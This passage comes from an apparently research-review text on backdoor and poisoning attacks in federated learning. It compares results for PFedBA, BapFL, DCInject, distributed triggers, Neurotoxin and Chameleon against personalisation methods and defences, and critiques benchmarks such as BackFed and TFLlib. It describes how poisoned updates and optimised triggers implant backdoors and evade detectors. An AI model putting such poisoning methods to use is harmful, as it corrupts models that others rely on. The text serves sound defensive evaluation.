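| 0.5 | 94.21 | 80.93 | 58.89 |
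| 3 | 99.96 | 99.93 | 68.27 |

Ye and colleagues attribute this to growing differences between clients' final layers. Missing classes could also contribute. At α = 0.1, nearly half of their 50 clients would have no images of the target class. If the attack failed on all of those clients and worked on almost all the others, the average would be a little over 50%, close to the 46.82% on MNIST. An attack that worked on about half of every client's images would give the same average. Distinguishing these cases would require separate results for each client.

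The number of shared layers also affects ASR and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, sharing six of the network's eleven layers instead of seven lowered the ASR of the older attacks by more than 40% and clean accuracy by only about 1%. Sharing even fewer layers gave more protection but reduced accuracy significantly. A paper that uses partial sharing should therefore report how many layers clients keep private.

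### Ten methods and an optimised trigger

*Lurking in the shadows* (Lyu, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested the PFedBA attack on ten personalisation methods, eight that share the whole model and two that share only part of it. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and the attacker controlled their training and optimised the trigger. The datasets were Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and N-BaIoT, a set of network traffic records from household devices. Without a defence, PFedBA's ASR was at least 82.7% in all 40 combinations of method and dataset.

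Lyu and colleagues average ASR and clean accuracy over honest clients, testing each client's model on that client's own data. The table compares PFedBA with a simpler attack in which malicious clients train on poisoned data and return the result.

| Method | Fashion-MNIST, simple attack (%) | Fashion-MNIST, PFedBA (%) | CIFAR-10, simple attack (%) | CIFAR-10, PFedBA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg with fine-tuning | 49.6 | 97.4 | 43.7 | 98.7 |
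| Ditto | 38.6 | 94.6 | 60.2 | 99.7 |
| pFedMe | 19.0 | 98.8 | 83.2 | 99.4 |
| FedRep | 29.1 | 93.3 | 59.8 | 99.4 |

Against the simple attack, the ranking of methods depended on the dataset. pFedMe had the lowest ASR of the four on Fashion-MNIST and the highest on CIFAR-10. FedRep did better than fine-tuning on Fashion-MNIST but worse on CIFAR-10, so partial sharing did not consistently protect clients even from an attack with no special training.

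The Fashion-MNIST split used α = 0.1, which would leave roughly half the clients with no images of the target class. PFedBA still averaged an ASR of 93.3% against FedRep. A missing target class therefore doesn't guarantee a low ASR, and experimenters need to test for that effect.

FedBN's results in the same study are doubtful. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 without a defence, Lyu and colleagues report 14 pairs of clean accuracy and ASR for FedBN, and 11 of them match the pairs for FedAvg with fine-tuning to the last decimal. Two different training methods are unlikely to match this closely by chance. The networks may have had no batch-normalisation layers for FedBN to keep private, or the code may have run the same procedure twice. FedRep is therefore the more reliable test of partial sharing in this study.

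Lyu and colleagues probably included images already in the target class when they measured ASR. With no attack, ASR was between 8.7% and 10.5% on Fashion-MNIST and between 0.9% and 1.8% on CIFAR-100, close to the target class's share of the images (10% and 1%). A CIFAR-100 model with 78% accuracy should give the target label to only about 0.2% of images from other classes if its errors are evenly spread. Including target-class images would add almost nothing to an ASR near 100%, but it would account for about half of the 19.0% for pFedMe.

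Baselines this low would also be surprising for an optimised trigger, so they probably come from an unoptimised one. If so, the results don't show how much of PFedBA's ASR depends on poisoning and how much its trigger would achieve on an unpoisoned personalised model.

### Why both findings can be true

The studies that found partial sharing robust and those that found it vulnerable tested very different attackers.

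| | The 600 experiments | BapFL | PFedBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker controls | Training data | Data and local training | Data and local training |
| Malicious clients | 1 of 100 or 200 | 2 of 50 | 10 of 100 |
| Takes part | Every tenth round | Every round, after convergence | When the server selects it |
| Malicious share of all updates | 1% or 0.5% | 40% | 10% on average |
| Patch on CIFAR-10 | 3 by 3 pixels | Fixed grid pattern | Optimised, 8 by 8 pixels |
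| Methods with partial sharing | FedRep, FedBN | FedPer | FedRep, FedBN |

The malicious share of updates differs between studies by a factor of 40 or more. In the BapFL experiments, the server selected only five clients per round and two of them were always malicious, which favors the attacker. With a single malicious client, or 20% of updates, Ye and colleagues still measured an ASR of 89.67% on MNIST and 53.52% on CIFAR-10. The attack stayed effective when the attacker took part in one round in eight but became much weaker at one in 16. Qin and colleagues' interval of ten rounds lies between these.

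Lyu and colleagues also use a larger patch. At 8 by 8 pixels, it covers 6.3% of a CIFAR-10 image, seven times as much as a 3 by 3 patch, and it sits in the centre, where it can hide part of the object. This may help explain why their simple attack had a success rate of 59.8% against FedRep, while the patch attack in Qin and colleagues' experiments stayed below 10%.

The evidence that private final layers help against a rare attacker who can only poison data is fairly good, because Ye and colleagues found a similar effect in a different system. It does not show that personalised systems resist backdoors in general. Some older attacks can still work against these systems. In Lyu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 tests, an existing attack that limits the size of its updates had a 96.9% success rate against Ditto.

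### Results from 2025 and 2026

Fan and colleagues based their attack, Bad-PFL, on features that models already associate with the target class. They report that it outperformed existing attacks on three datasets, including when the system had defences. They argue that any model trained on natural data will contain the backdoor, which makes an unpoisoned baseline essential.

In *DCInject*, Birhan, Wesego and colleagues (2026) report ASRs of 96.83% on CIFAR-10, 99.38% on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 100% on GTSRB (German traffic signs), all with partial sharing. Their trigger alters the frequencies that make up an image instead of covering a patch of it. After I-BAU, a method for removing backdoors from trained models, their attack still had an ASR of 90.30%, compared with 58.56% for an ordinary BadNets patch. Even the patch did far better than in Qin and colleagues' tests of FedRep.

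*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports attack success rate (ASR) separately for the attacker's model and the honest clients' models. The experiment used FedRep, which keeps each client's final layers private, and ran five random seeds with one malicious client out of four. The attacker's ASR averaged 1.7 points lower than the honest clients', with a 95% interval from 9.1 points lower to 5.7 points higher. The private final layers evidently did not protect the honest clients.

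The study also reports a significance test that found no difference between the attacker and the honest clients (p = 0.875). This adds little, because with five pairs the test cannot give a p-value below 0.0625. The narrow interval is better evidence that the two rates were similar.

The attack's overall success rate is much less certain. The 95% interval for ASR under FedRep ran from 23.5% to 103.1%, which implies a mean of about 63% and a standard deviation of about 32 points between seeds. Under FedAvg, the mean was 94.9% and the standard deviation 7.9 points. FedRep may have lowered the average, but five runs are too few to say by how much. The interval's upper limit is also above 100%, which is impossible for a success rate, so the usual formula fits these data badly.

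### Reporting clients separately

An average ASR of 50% could mean that the backdoor works on half of every client's images, or on all the images of half the clients and none of the others'. The second case is more dangerous for the affected clients, but the average is the same in both. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, only 4% of the 50 defence papers evaluated clients separately.

Khan and colleagues trained one global model on FEMNIST with a trimmed mean and tested it on each client's data. Accuracy was 82% overall but varied widely between clients. An untargeted attack lowered overall accuracy to 66%, and most clients fell below that. They did not test backdoors, but an average ASR could be misleading in the same way.

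Lyu and colleagues plot results for individual honest clients and state that PFedBA's ASR exceeded 80% on all of them, whatever the method or defence. This can be true only of the combinations they plotted, because under the FLAME defence on Fashion-MNIST the average ASR for one personalisation method was 73.8%, so some clients must have been below 80%.

A useful report would give the median, lowest and highest ASR across clients, and the share of clients whose ASR is above 50%. A plot of each client's ASR against its number of target-class training images would show whether the low values come mainly from clients that lack the class. Clean accuracy for the same clients would show whether the clients with a low ASR have working models.

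Results for single clients are much noisier than averages across clients. The FEMNIST version that Qin and colleagues used has 43,400 images from 200 clients, and a fifth are for testing, so an average client has about 43 test images. If its measured ASR is 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points. Among 200 clients, some would have unusually high or low ASRs by chance even if the backdoor worked equally well on all of them. Before concluding that some clients are more vulnerable, the experimenter should check that the same clients have high ASRs when training is repeated with new seeds.

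## Published results re-tested under common conditions

Researchers usually choose the settings in which they test their own attacks, so a high ASR may reflect the settings as much as the attack. Several groups have therefore rerun published attacks and defences under a single protocol. In these tests, some attacks did much worse than originally reported, while triggers optimised against the global model usually remained very effective.

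### BackFed

Most of the CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST results discussed so far come from BackFed, the benchmark suite that Dao and colleagues built. It has separate modules for the server, the clients and the poisoning, so a researcher can add a new attack and run it against every defence in the suite without rewriting the rest of the experiment.

The first version, from July 2025, contains 14 attacks and 17 defences, but the paper gives results for only eight attacks and 13 defences. A later version covers 10 attacks and 21 defences on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST and Tiny-ImageNet. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, lists the paper for 2026 but does not say whether it is a main conference or workshop paper.

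All the image experiments use the same threat model. The attacker controls 10% of the clients and can pass triggers and updates between them, but does not know the honest clients' data or the server's averaging rule. The server has no clean data, which rules out defences such as FLTrust.

In the abstract for ICLR, Dao and colleagues add that most backdoor attacks need so much training time and computation that a server could exclude them by setting a time limit. In IBA, for example, malicious clients keep training the trigger generator until the local ASR reaches a threshold, while honest clients have no comparable delay. Experimenters can set a time limit in the software, but the first version of the paper does not report how doing so changes ASR.

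### Triggers divided among clients

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2020) introduced the distributed trigger in *DBA* and reported that it had a higher ASR than a single patch shared by all malicious clients. Dao and colleagues found the opposite when both triggers had the same number of pixels. On CIFAR-10, the single patch had the higher ASR with 13 of the 14 server methods they tested. The table shows ten of these methods, with ASR averaged over the last 30 attack rounds.

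| Server's method | Fixed patch, ASR (%) | Distributed patch, ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 58.2 | 37.8 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 |
| RFA | 81.0 | 61.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 |
| RLR | 11.3 | 23.4 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 |
| DeepSight | 68.2 | 24.3 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6 | 2.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 |

The exception is RLR, under which ASR was erratic for every trigger.

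Dao and colleagues attribute the reversal to how the server selects clients. In the original experiments, all the attackers took part in the same rounds, so the model learned every fragment of the trigger at once. This almost never happens when the server selects clients at random. Suppose ten malicious clients split a trigger into four fragments, with three clients assigned to each of two fragments and two clients to each of the others. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, all four fragments are present in about one round in 630, so a 300-round attack would probably include no such round.

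When the attackers took part together, as in the original paper, the distributed trigger reached a higher ASR and lasted longer. This supports the explanation. But the first version of the BackFed paper gives no figures for the test, so readers can't tell how much of the gap closed or whether the distributed trigger overtook the fixed patch.

The distributed trigger also did worse in the single-shot test, which is harder to explain. Dao and colleagues describe that test as one in which all malicious clients take part in only one round. Random selection could still be the reason if each client attacked in a different round, but not if they all attacked in the same one, because the fragments would then have arrived together.

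The original assumption is unrealistic for phones but not for every federated system. Khan and colleagues distinguish cross-device training, where the server picks a few of many thousands of devices, from cross-silo training, where up to about 100 organisations such as banks and hospitals all take part in every round. In a cross-silo system, four malicious members would always take part together. Xie and colleagues' finding may therefore hold there, although an attacker might struggle to compromise four hospitals.

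### Durability methods and shared data

Neurotoxin and Chameleon are designed to keep a backdoor working after the attack ends. Neurotoxin mainly changes weights that honest clients rarely alter. Chameleon adjusts how the network represents triggered images relative to certain ordinary ones, called peer images. In both original evaluations, all malicious clients had the same dataset.

Dao and colleagues tested each method with malicious clients sharing one dataset and with each using its own, and found that this choice affected the method's effectiveness and durability. With separate data, each malicious client running Neurotoxin selects a different set of weights. Together the clients alter more of the network, including weights that honest clients also change, so honest training erases the backdoor more easily. Chameleon has a similar problem because each client learns different features.

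The main experiments use separate datasets, and the stated reason is that the attacker controls several different clients. But under the threat model, those clients can also share resources and the attacker fully controls local training, so the attacker could copy one dataset to all ten devices. Separate data is a reasonable assumption for an attacker who can't move data between devices, but it isn't the only realistic one.

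The comparison also changes the amount of data. At 500 images per client, ten clients with separate datasets hold up to 5,000 different images, while ten that share one client's dataset hold 500. A third run, in which the malicious clients have different images but the same class mix, would help show whether the methods need identical images or only similar data.

### Detection methods that raised ASR

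Three of the six detection methods made the fixed-patch attack on CIFAR-10 more successful than with no defence. ASR was 58.2% under plain FedAvg, but 68.2% with DeepSight, 81.6% with BackdoorIndicator and 84.2% with FLAME.

FLAME's detection rates may explain this result. In rounds with at least one attacker, about 15% of updates are malicious on average. FLAME removed 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it removed were malicious. These figures imply that it discarded nearly half of the honest updates, which would raise the malicious share of the remainder to about 23%. A difference in server learning rate between FLAME and FedAvg could also have contributed.

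High detection rates did not guarantee a low ASR either. In tests by Dao and colleagues, Multi-Krum caught 84.5% of the malicious updates in the A3FL attack, yet ASR was 60.5%. It caught 81.8% in the IBA attack, and ASR was 100%. Since optimised triggers reached an ASR of up to 60% before any poisoning, removing most of the poisoned updates leaves much of the triggers' effect in place. Reporting only detection rates could therefore hide a high ASR.

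### Ideal and practical settings

Chen and colleagues built another benchmark, TFLlib, to measure how much idealised experiments overstate the risk. They used CIFAR-10, FEMNIST, two text datasets and two tabular ones. The server selected 10 of the 100 clients in each round and used FedAvg without a defence. Between 1% and 10% of clients were malicious. The main measure was average ASR over the last tenth of training.

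They compared two settings, which differ in three ways.

| | Ideal setting | Practical setting |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Same class mix for every client, except on FEMNIST | Dirichlet split, α = 0.9 |
| Devices | Equally powerful | Weaker devices make fewer passes over their data |
| Network | Reliable | Some updates fail to reach the server |

In the ideal setting, several attacks had an average ASR close to 100% on many datasets, and the results changed fairly smoothly as the share of malicious clients rose. In the practical setting, ASR depended much more on the attack and the dataset and often varied more from round to round. Adding malicious clients sometimes lowered ASR. Several attacks still stayed strong on CIFAR-10 and both text datasets.

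The experiment can't show which of the three changes was responsible. Switching each one on or off separately gives eight combinations, and Chen and colleagues ran two of them. Based on the attacks, datasets and malicious shares they list, those two required 280 training runs and all eight would require 1,120, not counting repeats.

The uneven data are unlikely to explain a large drop on CIFAR-10, because α = 0.9 makes the class mix only mildly uneven across clients, less so than the α of 0.5 in BackFed. FEMNIST could help separate the causes, since its ideal setting keeps the original division by writer. If the practical setting keeps it too, any difference on FEMNIST comes only from devices and the network.

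It is unclear how severe the device and network problems were. Chen and colleagues draw a value between 0 and 1 for each client from a bell curve centred on zero, and the higher the value, the more likely the client's update is to be lost. They give the spread of the curve as 0.1. The average value is about 0.08 if this is a standard deviation and about 0.25 if it is a variance. If the value is the probability of losing an update, the server would lose about 8% or 25% of them.

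Chen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to attackers who do not take part in every round and control few clients, but their description of the set-up does not support this. They define the two settings only by data, devices and network, and say that malicious clients are selected at random, like honest ones. They do not describe a different selection rule for the ideal runs. If participation was random in both settings, it can't explain the gap between them, except to the extent that an unreliable network loses some malicious updates along with honest ones.

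Model replacement, in which a malicious client scales up its update, did poorly on both tabular datasets in the practical setting. This result is also hard to interpret, because Chen and colleagues argue that practical attackers should not scale their updates and do not state what scaling factor they used. If they removed the scaling, they tested ordinary data poisoning rather than model replacement.

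TFLlib gives fairly good evidence that a high ASR in one idealised experiment is a poor predictor of ASR under other conditions. It gives much weaker evidence about how attacker participation affects ASR. The BackFed test of distributed triggers is more informative about participation because it changed the participation rule directly.

### Weak attacks, slow training and few clients

Khan and colleagues reviewed 50 defence papers. They criticised the use of MNIST, IID data and global averages, and found three further weaknesses, which they illustrated by re-testing three defences. They used only untargeted attacks, so the results apply to backdoors only indirectly.

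About 40% of the papers used simple attacks, such as random noise or flipped labels. Even two sophisticated attacks had clearly different effects. On Fashion-MNIST at α = 0.1, a server using the trimmed mean had 86% accuracy without an attack, 59% under one attack and 51% under the other. FLDetector caught every malicious client in Khan and colleagues' basic tests on MNIST, but when they designed an attack specifically against it, it missed at least some in all but one configuration.

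Testing a backdoor defence only against a fixed patch can make it look stronger than it is. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Dao and colleagues, Krum held the fixed patch to an attack success rate of 5.1%, but the IBA attack reached 100% against the same defence.

About 40% of the papers trained with FedSGD, which needs many more rounds than FedAvg. In an earlier published experiment on MNIST that ran FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, an attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues reached 98% in 50 rounds with FedAvg, and the same kind of attack lowered accuracy only to 96%. With 20 malicious clients in every round, the attacker would send 40,000 poisoned updates in the FedSGD experiment and 1,000 in the FedAvg one.

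Slow training makes an attack look more damaging, and it can also make a defence look more useful because there is more damage to repair. The second effect matters for FedRecover, a defence that rebuilds a poisoned model mostly from estimates of what honest clients would have sent. In one test, FedRecover restored accuracy to about 76%, while a new model trained from scratch with the same number of real updates from honest clients reached about 80%. Papers on removing backdoors could include the same simple comparison.

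The speed of earlier training matters less for backdoors that start after the model has converged. How much the model changes per round during and after the attack matters more, and this also depends on the server learning rate.

Only 24% of the papers tested a cross-device system. To see whether scale matters, Khan and colleagues trained a language model on posts from 342,477 users of Stack Overflow, a website for programming questions. The attack seriously damaged the model when 20% of users were malicious, which would mean compromising more than 68,000 people's devices. When fewer than 5% were malicious, the attack had no effect, even though the server used an ordinary average.

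Large populations also rule out some defences, such as FLDetector, which judges each client by comparing its updates over several rounds. In this experiment, the server selected 50 clients in each of 1,500 rounds, so the average client took part 0.2 times and most never sent an update.

The 5% threshold doesn't carry over to backdoors, since Bagdasaryan and colleagues succeeded with full control of only 0.01% of clients.

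### Broad comparisons and random seeds

FLPoison, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, covers backdoors and other poisoning attacks. Dao and colleagues consider it the closest existing benchmark to their own, BackFed. Their main objection is that FLPoison is slow because it trains the simulated clients one after another, while BackFed trains several at once. With 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10, BackFed took less than a seventh of the time but used more memory.

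Faster software makes it practical to repeat experiments with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a run, but the BackFed tables give no standard deviations. Mazumdar and colleagues (August 2026) published a comparison with 500 cells that used a single seed throughout.

A ranking of defences based on one seed can be mostly noise. Suppose ten defences are equally good against an attack, and the attack success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. If each defence is run once, the best and worst results will differ by about 15 points on average.

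The variation is also hard to predict. *FUSE* (2026), which proposes a defence against untargeted attacks, reports results over five seeds. When the server used the trimmed mean, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.9 points under one attack and 13.5 under another, so no single margin of error would suit the whole table.

A broad comparison with one seed can still reveal general patterns. If the errors in 50 cells are independent and each has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard deviation of their average is only 0.7 points. But the errors may not be independent, because one seed may give every cell the same data split and the same malicious clients. Averaging the cells would not remove the effect of an unusual split. Running 100 cells with five seeds each would take as many runs as 500 cells with one seed, and would show how much the split affects the results.

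Large differences are less likely to depend on the seed. In five-seed tests, *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* found a mean backdoor ASR of 94.9% with FedAvg, 49.8% with the trimmed mean or median, and 6.4% with Krum. The trimmed mean and median gave the same result because, with only four clients, both average the two middle values.

Krum was much less consistent against untargeted attacks in the same study. It had the same mean (23.81) and standard deviation (10.01) under three different attacks, probably because it rejected the malicious client every time and chose the same honest updates whatever the attack was. If so, the variation between seeds came from relying on one honest client at a time.

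Running two defences on the same seeds makes the comparison more precise, because both face the same data split and the same selection of clients. *FUSE* does this and finds its defence better than FLTrust on all five seeds for each of three datasets. It also reports that the 95% bootstrap intervals, computed by repeatedly resampling the five differences, exclude zero. With the usual method this adds no evidence, because resampling five positive numbers always gives a positive average.

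### Limits of a common protocol

Using the same settings for every method can put some at a disadvantage. In BackFed, for example, the common server learning rate of 0.1 may have held back RLR. A benchmark could instead give each method the same number of trial runs to find its best settings. That would be closer to how an operator would use a defence, but it would take more computation, and the attacks would have to be tuned in the same way.

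Researchers also disagree about how strong an attacker a benchmark should assume. In their main attacks, Khan and colleagues let the attacker see the honest clients' updates and control 20% of clients, because a defence that withstands such an attacker should withstand weaker ones. Chen and colleagues reject both assumptions as impractical. The stronger attacker is suitable for testing a claim that a defence is secure, but a weaker one is better for estimating the risk to a particular system, where a defence that fails against the stronger attacker may still be adequate.

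Dao and colleagues found bugs in other groups' code, but they acknowledge that their own may misplace triggers or use poor settings for defences such as FLAME. FLDetector's results on CIFAR-10 are worth checking because they were the same against all five triggers, with a precision of 40.0% and a recall of 20.0%. With ten malicious clients, it would get these figures if it flagged the same five clients every time, two of them malicious. It may have made its decision before the attacks affected the updates.

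Some of their written conclusions also differ from their tables. They say that Multi-Krum reduced the ASR of the fixed, distributed and edge-case attacks to below 20%, but the edge-case ASR was 35.4%. They also say that optimised triggers defeated every detection method, although BackdoorIndicator reduced the ASR of A3FL from 96.9% to 17.2%. The tables are the better source for the numbers because the raw results are easier to compare there.

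Even a correct benchmark may not resemble any real system. Plain FedAvg is a sensible default, since 11 of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues surveyed offered no defence against poisoning. But seven of the 14 supported secure aggregation, which hides individual updates from the server and so prevents it from running detectors that inspect them. The protocol also varies within BackFed, where malicious clients poison 20 of every 64 images in the image experiments but all of their examples in the text experiments.

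Independent benchmarks can help find such problems. *BackDFL* has its own versions of the distributed trigger, Neurotoxin, A3FL and IBA, and supports systems with and without a central server. Researchers could run these attacks in both suites with the same split, schedule and server learning rate. If the ASRs differed by more than the variation between seeds, at least one suite would have a bug or a setting missing from its paper.
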